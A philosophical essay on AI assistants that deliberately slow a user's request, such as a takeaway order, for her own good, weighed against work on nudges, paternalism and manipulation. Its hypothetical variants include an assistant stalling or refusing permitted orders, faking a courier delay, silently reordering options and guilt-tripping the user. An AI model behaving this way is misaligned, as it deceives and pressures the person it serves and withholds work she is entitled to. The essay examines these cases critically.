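# Friction added by AI assistants: legitimate nudging or manipulation

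## What friction from an AI assistant is

In software design, friction is anything that makes a task slower or more laborious. Designers have mostly tried to remove it, and AI assistants remove much of it by carrying out tasks that users request in ordinary language. Some researchers now want to add a little back deliberately, because people sometimes regret what they can get too easily. An assistant that adds friction for this reason intervenes, even if only mildly, in a decision that belongs to its user. Whether that is permissible depends on what autonomy, paternalism and manipulation are, which philosophers were debating long before AI assistants existed.

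Take Dana, an adult with an ordinary habit. She has told her assistant that she wants to stop ordering takeaway late at night. At 11 pm she asks it to order. The assistant can simply place the order, which is the baseline for judging any other response, and commercial products already work in roughly this way. Amazon's *Alexa Plus orders food from Grubhub and Uber Eats naturally* describes an assistant that takes delivery orders in conversation, and The News International's *DoorDash now lets you order food by texting an AI agent* (2026) reports on a service that accepts them by text message, including a repeat of a regular order. Suppose, though, that Dana's assistant predicts she will regret the meal. It might respond in one of six other ways:

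- Reminder: it says "You told me you wanted to stop this. Order anyway?" and orders if she says yes.
- Question: it asks her why she wants the food and will order only after she answers.
- Open delay: it holds the order for ten minutes, says that it is doing so and why, and offers a button to skip the wait.
- Disguised delay: it holds the order for the same ten minutes but displays "looking for couriers".
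- Silent redirect: it lists a quick recipe first and the restaurant last, without saying that it chose the order to steer her.
- Pleading: it asks again after each yes and tells her she is letting herself down.

The assistant doesn't refuse Dana's request in any of the six cases, but in each one it puts an unnecessary obstacle between her and her food. Friction here means anything an assistant deliberately adds that makes a request slower, harder or less direct to fulfil than necessary. The silent redirect counts, even though Dana may only have to scroll to the bottom of a list.

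### How the friction works

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, looked for recurring ways that designers slow people down. They found 73 designs in 24 recent papers on human-computer interaction, on subjects from phone overuse to programming lessons. Most used one of three mechanisms. Eliciting a contribution means requiring the user to supply information, reasoning, judgement or action that the ordinary interaction would not need. For example, one app asks people what they intend to do each time they unlock their phone. Restricting access means delaying, gating or conditionally withholding something that would otherwise be available immediately, as when a breathing animation plays before an app opens. Reshaping output means changing the amount, form, organisation or role of what the system presents, as in a YouTube client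 with a mode that hides recommended videos.

Four of Dana's versions are easy to place. The question elicits a contribution, since Dana must give a reason that the order itself does not require. The silent redirect reshapes output. Both delays restrict access, for the same length of time. The reminder is harder to place. It shows Dana her own stated aim, rather like a Facebook extension that asks users their purpose when they open the site and keeps displaying it. Chen and Gero count that extension as eliciting. But the reminder mainly holds the order until Dana confirms it, and they class pop-ups that interrupt an action and make the user choose between revising and continuing as restricting access. The reminder belongs with those pop-ups. So does the pleading, which holds the order again after every yes and adds a reproach each time. Not every design fits a single mechanism, and Chen and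 Gero entered four designs under two mechanisms and left others under none.

Four of the six versions therefore share a mechanism: the reminder, the pleading, the open delay and the disguised delay. Few people would judge these alike. The mechanism explains how the assistant slows Dana down, but it is little help in deciding whether she has grounds for complaint.

The purpose of the friction matters more. Chen and Gero wanted to keep writers involved in their own work, and they dropped designs that locked a chatbot's answer away for a long time, because the wait seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and risked feeling punitive. They allowed that long delays may suit friction meant to discourage an activity, which is the aim of Dana's assistant. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) calls this kind of friction "saving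 me from myself". It is for people who have a clear goal and a motive to change, but who give in to temptation in a "hot" state when they would resist it in a "cold" one. The paper lists waiting periods among the tactics. It treats friction against autopilot separately, since a person acting out of routine may feel no temptation and may only need to notice what she is doing. Dana could be in either condition at 11 pm, and a reminder might be enough if her attention has lapsed but might do nothing if she has a craving.

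### What else can hold up an order

An assistant may slow or obstruct a request for reasons unrelated to protecting the user from her own choice, and the arguments about paternalism do not apply in those cases.

Refusal is the clearest case. If the assistant won't place the order no matter what Dana says, she can't use it to get the food, and the dispute is then about what an assistant is obliged to do. Pleading can also become refusal. An assistant that answered every yes with another appeal would never place the order, even though it appeared to be asking her.

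Some friction protects third parties rather than the user. Suppose Dana wants to pay with her flatmate's card and the assistant checks with the flatmate first. The wait may annoy her as much as the open delay would, but it protects the flatmate's money. Friction can also serve both purposes, for instance if the takeaway comes out of a budget the two of them share. In the case as described, only Dana has anything at stake, so only her own good can justify any friction.

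The research literature uses "friction" most loosely when it covers clarifying questions. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) defines positive friction as intentional moves that slow an interaction for a long-term benefit, though they may not be strictly necessary to the task and users may not welcome them. This fits Dana's case well. However, the paper's category of "probing" also includes questions a booking system can hardly do without, such as which part of Cambridge a traveller would like to stay in. A narrower definition is more useful here. If Dana has two addresses and hasn't said which one she means, asking her is part of doing the job. Asking why she is hungry is friction, because the order could go ahead without the answer. The summary of items and prices that Amazon shows before a purchase is not friction by this definition, because it lets the user check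 that the order is the one she wanted without questioning whether she should want it.

Other delays are unintended, as when an app really is looking for couriers. The disguised delay depends on such waits, since Dana puts up with the message only because she thinks the wait is real.

### Autonomy and paternalism

Autonomy is a person's ability and right to run her life by her own judgement. The ability varies, and tiredness or drink may reduce it for an evening. The right is a claim on other people, and she does not lose it by choosing badly. John Stuart Mill held that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even where another would be better in itself.

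Dana has exercised her judgement twice, once in resolving to stop and once in asking for food. Her request may be akratic, meaning that it goes against her own better judgement. She may equally have given up the resolution, or have worked late and decided that tonight is an exception. The assistant cannot tell from the request alone which of these is true.

People who write about how AI systems should behave have not settled how an assistant should act in a case like Dana's. *SIGMA* (2026), a research paper, includes a specification that a model should point out risks the user may not have considered and then respect her choice, because she has to live with the consequences. Dana has plainly considered the risks already, so even the reminder goes slightly beyond this specification, and the pleading clearly violates it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) allows more room for intervention. It leaves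 open when a system might constrain, redirect or resist a user's stated or short-term preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. The second question is easier in Dana's case because she set the goal herself.

Paternalism is interfering with or steering a person's choice for her own good without her agreement. *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions for X to act paternalistically towards Y by doing Z: Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, X acts without Y's consent, and X acts only because X believes Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

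The last of these holds by stipulation in all six versions. It is less clear whether Dana consented. She told the assistant what she wanted to stop doing, but she did not ask it to get in her way. In the disguised delay and the silent redirect, she can hardly agree or object, because she does not know that anything is happening. Dworkin reads the condition to cover such cases, since someone can act without her consent even if she has not refused.

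He calls interference the trickiest condition. His clear examples include lying to someone, which covers the disguised delay, and imposing requirements on her, which covers the question. The silent redirect is more doubtful, because every restaurant is still on the list and Dana can do whatever she could do before. *Internal and External Paternalism* gives a definition under which the redirect does interfere, because it covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as with her freedom to act. This seems the better reading for software that works mainly on how people decide. On the narrower reading, hardly any friction would count as paternalistic, and there would be no term for the objection Dana is most likely to raise. The reminder comes closest to not interfering at all, since the assistant tells her one true thing and then does as she asks.

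Dworkin's entry draws two distinctions that help show how much paternalism a defender of friction has to accept. A weak paternalist would interfere only with means that defeat a person's own ends, while a strong paternalist would also override ends that seem mistaken. An assistant that holds Dana to her resolution can claim to be weakly paternalistic only while she still has that resolution. The second distinction is between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interference to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowingly, and if she is, her choice stands. In Mill's example, one may stop a man about to step onto a damaged bridge if there is no way to warn him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew about the damage. The assistant's reminder and perhaps its question look like soft paternalism, but its pleading cannot count as soft because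 it continues after Dana has made herself clear.

### From persuasion to coercion

Paternalism concerns why someone interferes, and other terms describe how. The methods range from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons and leaves her to weigh them, to coercion, which Kiener defines in *Coercion* as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. None of the six versions is coercive, but an assistant would be coercing Dana if it threatened to report the order to her doctor unless she cancelled it.

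Manipulation lies between the two, and people usually use the word as a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists continual nagging and inducing guilt as examples, and the pleading does both. But philosophers disagree about whether everything in between is manipulation, and about whether its defining feature is bypassing reason, tricking people or putting pressure on them. This disagreement matters for the open delay. The assistant persuades Dana by giving her an honest reason for the wait, but it then makes her wait or press a button, which is not an argument, a trick or a threat.

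Small changes in wording can move a message a long way along the range. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), on chatbots that support patients, classes "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?" as acceptable and "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family" as manipulative. The acceptable prompt has the same form as Dana's reminder, and the pleading is not far from the manipulative one.

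### How an assistant differs from a cafeteria

Much of the debate about steering people for their own good developed around simpler settings, especially a cafeteria whose manager puts the healthy dishes at eye level. This is choice architecture, the way options are arranged and presented to someone who is choosing. A pre-ticked box on a web form is another example. The silent redirect is similar to both, since something has to come first in a list, as on a shelf. The other five versions need an assistant, or at least something much more active than a shelf. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions on the user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. Much of the difference between an assistant and a shelf follows from that definition.

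Unlike a shelf, an AI assistant can talk, so it can persuade Dana by giving her a reason and considering her reply. Talking also lets it nag her or lie to her.

An AI assistant may also remember what a user has told it. The cafeteria manager doesn't know which students are trying to eat better and has to guess what would be good for most of them, whereas Dana has told her assistant what she wants. This makes the assistant's friction easier to defend, because the goal is hers, but also more intrusive, because the assistant uses something she once mentioned to slow her down at 11 pm.

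Memory lets an assistant adapt to one person. Everyone in the queue sees the same shelf, and anybody who objects to the arrangement can point to it. Nobody else sees a list arranged for Dana alone, and she has no neutral version to compare it with. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in extended reality, makes the AI a "choice architect" that slightly changes salience and friction so that options consistent with the user's goals are easier to notice. It warns that the same mechanism can become manipulation.

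Finally, the assistant may carry out the act itself. A student who wants chips can reach past the salad and take them, but Dana has left the ordering to her assistant. When it holds the order back, it stops doing a job she gave it, and she may see this as more like an employee stalling than a badly arranged menu. She can still order through the restaurant's own app if she thinks of it, but she has no reason to when the delay is disguised.

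### Manipulative, paternalistic, justified

Any piece of friction raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Whether it is manipulative depends on the method of influence. Whether it is paternalistic depends on the motive and on whether the user consented. Whether it is justified depends on what the assistant ought to do, all things considered.

Whether friction is manipulative and whether it is paternalistic are separate questions. An assistant that pleaded with Dana to add a dessert because the restaurant paid a commission would be manipulative but not paternalistic, since it would not be acting for her good. The open delay is probably paternalistic if she never agreed to it, but it is hard to see how it is manipulative. The disguised delay is plausibly both. The question hides nothing and does no harm, but Dana could still fairly resent having to account for her supper to software,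 so showing that a form of friction is not manipulative does not show that it treats her with respect.

Finding that an act is manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong, either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Irving plausibly does nothing wrong on balance. His act is also plausibly pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, so there is always a reason against it even if other reasons outweigh it. He would have done better to find an honest way to help her. Dana is also in danger of backsliding on her resolution, but she risks much less than Tonya, and her assistant can already help her honestly by reminding her and then doing as she says.

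## Nudges and libertarian paternalism

Many people would call Dana's reminder a nudge. This sense of the word comes from *Nudge* (2008), in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that institutions may steer people towards better choices as long as people remain free to choose otherwise. They called this view libertarian paternalism. It is the best-known defence of steering people for their own good, and it seems to suit an assistant that slows a takeaway order without refusing it.

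### What counts as a nudge

Harvard Law School's *Intelligent design* quotes the definition of a nudge from Thaler and Sunstein's book: any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Thaler and Sunstein set a similar condition for libertarian paternalism as a whole, quoted on Pomona College's course page *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, that choices should not be "blocked, fenced off, or significantly burdened".

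Two of these clauses treat all six of Dana's versions alike. None of the versions changes the price of the food, so none changes her economic incentives in any ordinary sense. (The pleading makes her feel guilty, which is a cost, though not an economic one.) Whether each version has a predictable effect is a matter for experiment. If Dana dismissed the reminder every night without a thought, it would not be a nudge, because it would not alter anything. Assuming that each version works at least some of the time, the other clauses separate them like this:

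| Version | Part of the choice architecture? | Every option open? | Easy and cheap to avoid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Yes, if telling her something counts | Yes | Yes, with one word |
| Question | Yes, if asking for a reason counts | She can order, but not without explaining | Doubtful: any answer will do, but she must give one |
| Open delay | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one press |
| Disguised delay | Yes, through a false message | Yes, after ten minutes | No |
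| Silent redirect | Yes | Yes | Yes, by scrolling |
| Pleading | Only loosely | Only if it eventually stops | No |

Scholars disagree about how broadly to interpret "choice architecture". Sunstein counts reminders and warnings as nudges, along with default rules and GPS devices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this use is broad enough to include any influence that preserves freedom of choice, even slipping valium into a rich uncle's dinner before asking him for a loan. He reserves "nudge" for changes to the circumstances of a choice, such as a car-park gate that opens only after the driver has taken back her credit card. By that standard, the silent redirect is a nudge and the delays probably are too, but the reminder is information and the pleading is social pressure.

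Even on the broad use of "nudge", it is hard to say whether the question counts as one. Dana can type "hungry" and get her food, but she asked to order without discussion, and the question prevents that. A button to skip the question would remove the doubt. The delay disguised as a courier shortage more clearly fails to count, because it has no such button and Dana has no reason to look for a way around it.

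Thaler and Sunstein give a second definition, quoted on the Pomona page, in which a nudge is a factor that significantly alters the behaviour of "Humans" even though "Econs", the perfectly rational agents of economics textbooks, would ignore it. An Econ in Dana's place would ignore the reminder, because she never forgets anything, and would read the whole list however the assistant ordered it. But on seeing "looking for couriers", she would conclude that the food was going to be late, and she might well cook instead. The disguised delay would work on a perfectly rational person because it gives her a false belief to reason from, so on this definition it is a lie rather than a nudge.

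The reminder, the open delay and the silent redirect all meet the main definition, at least on the broad use. Dana can see what the assistant is doing in the first two but not in the silent redirect. The definition doesn't capture that difference because it concerns what she can choose and how hard it is to choose, not what she knows. It also doesn't specify a purpose; as Hausman observes, marketing is the home of nudging. Calling a piece of friction a nudge therefore claims only that Dana keeps her options, and those who raise the most influential philosophical objection to nudging accept that she does.

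### Control over one's own choosing

Hausman and Brynn Welch made this objection in a 2010 article, *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* Hausman and Welch separate freedom, in the narrow sense of the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, which they define as the control she has over her own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge hardly changes the alternatives. But if it pushes her towards one of them by something other than rational persuasion, her action reflects the tactics of whoever arranged the choice as well as her own assessment.

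Their example is an employer who wants her staff to save for retirement. If she sets up a voluntary plan, they save more mainly because they have a new option. If she instead designs a scheme around what she knows about the limits of their decision-making, she may get the same savings, but partly by managing how they decide.

Hausman and Welch argue that, to the extent that nudges are attempts to undermine a person's control over her deliberation, they are "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion" (quoted in Gingerich 2015). They defend this with a thought experiment in which subliminal messages work and a government flashes "Brush your teeth!" during prime-time television. A driver who resents the seat-belt law but buckles up to avoid a fine still chooses to do so, though the law has narrowed his options. A viewer who brushes his teeth because of the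 message does not choose to in that way. The message interferes more with a person's thinking than the law does, even though the law is more restrictive.

This comparison also applies to Dana. An assistant that refused to order her food would restrict her more than the silent redirect does, but she would know it had refused and could use the restaurant's own app. If the silent redirect works, she cooks and thinks she did so only because she felt like it.

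Hausman and Welch exempt cooling-off periods and mandated choice from their criticism of nudges. In their view, these counteract flaws in people's decision-making without pushing them towards one option, and so may improve their ability to choose rationally. The open delay resembles a cooling-off period because it gives a craving ten minutes to fade before Dana decides. The likeness is imperfect, because the assistant delays only the choice it is trying to discourage, and she can tell from the wait which option it favours. Still, it tells her the reason for the delay, and she can judge whether that reason is good.

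A similar defence applies to the reminder. Sunstein (2024) rejects the charge that the point of nudging is to exploit human biases, arguing that a reminder may respond to inattention but does not exploit it. He seems right about reminders, but his defence does not cover the silent redirect, which depends on Dana taking whatever is near the top instead of considering the whole list.

People find arguments more convincing from someone with a soft smile or an air of authority, and an assistant's tone may affect them in the same way. Rational persuasion may therefore never be pure enough for this contrast. Hausman and Welch accept that it is impure but argue that its aim is still different, because offering someone facts and valid arguments differs from taking advantage of her inattention. So a warm tone need not turn Dana's reminder into something else, provided the assistant relies on the fact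 it reports.

Another reply is that a person influenced by a nudge may still be reasoning well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, defends this possibility but raises the new worry that a nudge's designer can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designer's ends. Dana might see the recipe, notice that it takes ten minutes and uses what she has in the fridge, and decide to make it. Her reasoning is sound, but the assistant chose what she would reason about first in order to get this result.

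### Whether steering is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging often say that it is impossible to avoid steering people. Thaler (2008), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, gave a class under the heading "Why it is impossible not to nudge". The standard illustration is Carolyn, who decides how a school cafeteria arranges its food. *The Cafeteria* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2009) compares her to an architect, who must eventually build a particular building. She too must choose a particular arrangement, and any arrangement can affect what the students eat. The argument has these steps:

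1. Anyone who offers people options has to arrange them in some way.
2. Every arrangement leads people to take some options more often than they would under another arrangement.
3. So anyone who offers people options influences what they choose, whether or not she means to.
4. Nobody does wrong merely by doing what she cannot avoid.
5. So it is not wrong in itself to influence people through the arrangement of their options, and Carolyn may as well pick the arrangement that does them most good.

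The argument concludes that deliberate influence is acceptable because some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation challenges this inference with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, the fact that people always undergo some unintended non-rational influence does not by itself make it legitimate to use such influence on purpose.

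Carolyn has a better case than Jones. She means well, and she may find it harder than he would to stop aiming. Jones can hold on to a rail, whereas Carolyn must put something at eye level and already knows what will happen if she puts the chips there. But the argument still fails on both points. If her good intentions justify what she does, the justification is the benefit to the students, and the inevitability adds nothing. And she can know the effect of an arrangement without choosing it for that effect, since she could set the dishes out in whatever order the kitchen finished them. Hausman and Welch reach a similar conclusion. They accept that shaping choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it, but add that calculated shaping still imposes one person's will on another, even where chance would have distorted the choice just as much.

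The argument's first step fails for most of Dana's versions. A list of restaurants has to be in some order, but the assistant could sort it by distance, price or what she usually orders. It did not need to include a recipe, since she asked for takeaway. Nor did it need to add a delay, reminder, question or plea, because it could simply place the order.

The argument does cover wording. Doctors must state the outcomes of an operation as survival rates or as fatality rates, and if they give both, they must give one first. An assistant that reminds Dana of her resolution also has to phrase the reminder somehow. "Order anyway?" slightly discourages the order, and "Shall I go ahead?" does so less. Having to choose some wording may excuse this slight influence, but it does not explain why the assistant spoke up at all.

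A defender could correctly answer that an assistant with no friction isn't neutral either. The service's design lets Dana order a meal by sending a message, which makes takeaway more likely than when she had to ring the restaurant and read out her address. So even an assistant that just does as she asks influences her. But Dana's request provides a baseline that the cafeteria lacks. When Carolyn lays out the counter, no student has asked for anything yet, so no arrangement simply carries out their requests. Because Dana has made a request, anything the assistant does beyond carrying it out needs its own justification.

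### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein justify nudges by saying that a good nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The test is the chooser's own view, whatever an official or a manager thinks is good for them. The economist Robert Sugden has asked what this means, and he and Sunstein argued about it in print.

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, claims that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of the phrase. In one, a person's own judgement is what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. No actual person has these, so the judgement belongs to an imagined rational agent inside her. This agent has stable preferences, but ordinary human psychology stops it from acting on them. Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein assume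 this agent exists without explaining it, and that they offer no independent way of telling an error from a preference. They also give no reason to think that a person free of error would choose the same food however the cafeteria displayed it. If her choice still varied with the display, Carolyn could not use that person's "true" preference to decide how to arrange the counter.

He thinks that, as a result, Thaler and Sunstein often reason in the wrong order in *Nudge*. They take it as obvious that obesity is bad for people, and they infer that obese people must be making mistakes. That may be medically sound, but it relies on an expert's judgement of what is good for people rather than their own.

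At other times the phrase refers to something people actually say. Sugden retells a story from *Nudge* about a dinner party at which Thaler noticed his guests filling up on cashew nuts and took the bowl to the kitchen. They thanked him at once. They had wanted to stop even while they were eating, so it is fair to say they were better off by their own judgement. Sugden accepts the standard in cases like this, where someone admits to a failure of self-control, but he doubts there are many of them.

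To show why, he imagines a questionnaire for Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer who knows what dieticians advise and usually has the cake. She might say that she can't resist it, that she will eat better when she is older, or that her grandparents were all fat and lived to a great age. Sugden guesses that most people would rather give an answer like the last two than confess to weakness. Jane might also say that she has resolved not to eat cake very often but has it when she is in the mood, because she doesn't believe in being "obsessive" about her resolutions. If she says this calmly, on reflection, nobody is entitled to claim that eating the cake goes against her own judgement.

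Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that he and Thaler accept the charge of paternalism, in a mild form, and use the standard to limit what paternalists may do, not to rebut the charge. His model is a GPS device, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination. He calls this paternalism about means, not ends. He also thinks it is often reasonable to suppose that people have preferences that ignorance or bias keeps them from satisfying. One of his examples is Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets, and is very glad to get his doctor's text messages.

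Sunstein asked about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, whether they had any self-control problems. Seventy per cent agreed that they did and 22 per cent disagreed.

Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objects that the survey question covered any issue of self-control, large or small, in any part of life, so it was very easy to say yes. It also began with the words "Many people believe", which he calls "a classic nudge in itself". He prefers to count how many people use tools designed to restrain them. He cites a news report that one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users had a panic button that let them lock themselves out, which led to about 3,000 locked accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900. That comparison isn't decisive either, since many people who admit to a weakness would never lock themselves out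 of anything. Sugden is more convincing about the GPS. The driver asked for directions, and if following hired expertise means submitting to paternalism, then every mechanic and gardener is a paternalist and the term is no longer useful.

Dana's case looks much easier than Jane's. Dana set her goal herself, so the assistant doesn't have to work it out by imagining a rational agent inside her. If she also feels at 11 pm that she is letting her resolution slip, she is like the guests with the cashews. Sugden and Sunstein would then agree that stopping her from ordering makes her better off as judged by herself.

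The assistant doesn't know that Dana feels this. She may have come round to Jane's view of resolutions, in which case tonight's order fits everything she believes. Even if she hasn't, her stated wish and her request are different judgements, and the assistant needs some way to choose between them. Sunstein discusses Thomas, a patient who agrees to an operation when his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and who would have refused if the doctor had stressed what he could lose with it. Sunstein says that Thomas will be content either way. Sugden points out that shortly before surgery Thomas might read a website that puts the risks first and wish he had refused. Thomas's judgement of what is better for him depends on the setting in which he makes it, and Dana's may too. If at breakfast she disapproves of takeaway and at 11 pm she wants it, the assistant can't use "as judged by herself"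 to decide which judgement to follow.

The breakfast judgement may not be the real one. Hausman gives the example of a friend, a borderline diabetic, who took a second helping of chocolate mousse at a party and was ashamed the next morning. She identifies with her morning preferences, but Hausman says she could be wrong about herself and might be a repressed epicure who has not yet shaken off an ascetic upbringing. He concludes that policymakers should stop looking for true preferences and rely on rules of thumb about what is good for most people. A cafeteria that displays its healthier dishes prominently will do little harm and probably help many customers, even though nobody knows which ones. Such rules are workable for a cafeteria, but they are less useful to an assistant that deals with one person and justifies its friction by what that particular person wants.

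Another weakness of the standard is that the assistant could meet it by deceiving Dana, however much it knew about her. Hausman takes the standard to concern the outcome of a nudge, not the experience of undergoing one, which a person may never notice. Suppose the assistant uses the disguised delay. Dana gets tired of waiting for a courier, makes toast, goes to bed and is pleased with herself in the morning. She is better off as judged by herself, but the assistant lied to her to bring this about. Her goal gives the assistant a reason to help her, but it doesn't determine which kinds of help are acceptable.

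### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein has since extended libertarian paternalism to AI. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers who lack information or suffer from behavioural biases. Such consumers impose costs on their future selves, which economists call internalities. A takeaway that Dana regrets is a small internality. Because consumers care about different things, Sunstein wants the engines to be highly personalised and to leave people a great deal of freedom. His *Brave New World?* (2024) adds that the engines might take account of costs to other people, and might nudge or even require consumers to do so.

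In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines can help people overcome ignorance and bias while preserving their autonomy and respecting their dignity, so "liberal AI" is not a contradiction in terms. He also warns that self-interested companies might use the engines to exploit the weaknesses they are supposed to correct, and that the engines might deceive or manipulate people or have biases of their own. He thinks legal safeguards are necessary.

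*Brave New Nudge*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists who want AI to serve human flourishing, criticizes the proposal even when it works as intended. It opens with a person much like Dana, who eats sensibly all day and loses her self-control at 10 pm. The engine keeps every option on her menu but rearranges them so that she is more likely to choose what she would if she were thinking clearly. The essay's concern is that this may work.

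Part of the criticism concerns Sunstein's reading of Mill, which the essay presents as the view that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. That argument weakens if a machine comes to know them better. But Mill also held that people develop judgement only by using it. Someone who accepts a good recommendation for every important decision over ten years may do well each time and end up unable to decide without help. She can still opt out, but she has lost much of the judgement that would make opting out worthwhile. The essay argues that choice engines increase "agency", the ability to get what one wants, while eroding "autonomy", the ability to determine what to want.

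The essay's evidence for this decline is indirect. It cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams they took without it. Those students had help with the work itself, which is different from having a menu rearranged. If the worry is sound, it does not apply equally to all versions of Dana's case. The silent redirect spares her from thinking about her resolution, while the reminder and the question make her think about it. An assistant that simply placed the order would not exercise her judgement either. People who fear that smooth, well-aimed help will weaken judgement therefore have a reason to welcome some friction, if it lets the user decide.

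The other part of the criticism is harder to answer. An engine that steers people towards what they would choose without bias must first classify some behaviour as bias and some as preference. It might count one late meal as a failure of self-control and another as a reasonable decision to enjoy the evening. The Cosmos Institute argues that the engine therefore sets the standard by which it judges the person, who mistakes the result for a discovery about what she really wants. This is close to Sugden's complaint about the inner rational agent. Better data would not remove the difficulty. Sugden points out in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?* that empirical methods cannot retrieve hidden, unbiased preferences if people do not have them. An assistant with a record of every meal Dana has ordered might predict very accurately when she will regret one, but it would still have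 to decide whether her regret or her appetite counts as the mistake. With the silent redirect, the assistant makes that decision itself instead of leaving it to Dana, as it does with the reminder.

### Open friction as an insult

Dana may still dislike being asked the question. Critics of nudging have long suspected that it is condescending. Jeremy Waldron, whom Gingerich quotes, found "an element of insult" in it.

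The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave an influential account of why paternalism is insulting in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). On her view, a paternalist substitutes her own judgement or agency for another person's, in a matter that is properly the other person's to control, because she regards her own as superior. This attitude is insulting because it disrespects the other person's authority over their own life, whether or not the paternalist restricts anyone's liberty. George Tsai extended this account to giving reasons in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014). Someone who offers good arguments can still act paternalistically if she does it because she distrusts the other person's ability to weigh the matter, and if her intervention crowds out their chance to weigh it for themselves.

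Tsai's argument counts against the reminder, which otherwise does best of the six. The assistant spoke because it expected Dana to choose badly if it kept quiet. If she remembered what she had said and was already weighing it, she could fairly feel that the assistant had interrupted her to tell her what she was already thinking. But the offence is slight, because the assistant reports something Dana said, adds no opinion about her diet, and orders as soon as she says yes. In Shiffrin's terms, it hardly substitutes its judgement for hers, since she decides what happens.

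The question does worse, because Dana has made up her mind and the assistant won't act until she explains herself. It accepts any explanation, so it isn't really judging her reasons, but that may make the demand more irritating. Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, gives grounds for doubting a defence that a designer might offer, that the question returns the decision to her. People sometimes choose not to choose, perhaps because they are busy, find a decision tedious, or prefer to leave it to somebody else. An institution that makes them decide anyway, because it thinks deciding is good for them, overrides that choice. Sunstein asks whether refusing to let someone delegate a decision insults or honours their dignity, and he finds it at least plausible that respect for autonomy includes respect for people's decisions about when to choose.

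Dana has made more of the decision herself than the people in Sunstein's examples, since she has chosen the food and delegated only the ordering. The question reopens a decision she regards as finished. Sunstein accepts that requiring choice may sometimes serve people's welfare, because a decision not to choose can come from a bias towards the present. Dana's reluctance to think at 11 pm may be part of her problem. He prefers a compromise, which is to ask people to choose but let them fall back on a default if they would rather not. In Dana's case, the assistant would ask why she wants the food and offer "just order it" beside the answer box.

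Despite these complaints, an assistant doesn't necessarily show respect by saying nothing. Suppose Dana told a friend last week that she wanted to stop ordering late at night, and now he sits next to her and silently watches her do it. He may think it's her business, but he may also not care, or never have thought she meant it, and she would have reason to be hurt if she found that out. The resolution was Dana's own judgement too, so ignoring it isn't obviously more respectful than mentioning it.

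This is a good defense of the reminder but a weaker defense of the question, because a friend who mentioned the resolution and then held on to her phone until she explained herself would be overbearing. It also depends on judgment that a friend has and an assistant may lack. A friend can see that she has had a terrible day and decide to say nothing. He also knows that a remark that was kind on Monday will be tiresome by Thursday. An assistant that repeats the same sentence every night at 11 pm does not take this into account.

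## Sludge: friction that works against the user

A reminder that Dana finds tiresome takes only a few seconds, and the assistant gives it for her sake. Much of the friction people meet elsewhere does not serve them. *Sludge and Ordeals* (Sunstein, 2019) cites an analysis by Citizens Advice, a network of British charities, of people stuck with gym memberships, streaming services and other subscriptions they did not want. They had paid an average of £160 each over three months, and companies had at first refused nine out of ten of those who tried to cancel. Thaler calls burdens like these "sludge".

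### Which friction counts as sludge

Nobody disputes that obstructing a cancellation is sludge. The disagreement is over friction that might do people good, like the open delay.

Thaler (2018) introduced the term "sludge" in a short editorial, *Nudge, not sludge*, and told Quartz that its two defining characteristics are "Friction and bad intentions." He does not apply the friction criterion strictly. Newall (2022) points out in *What is sludge?* that the editorial's examples include Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme, which robbed investors with little friction. Newall also thinks Thaler would class helpful friction as a nudge, because Thaler's earlier work covered Christmas clubs, which are savings accounts that pay no interest and lock the money away until Christmas.

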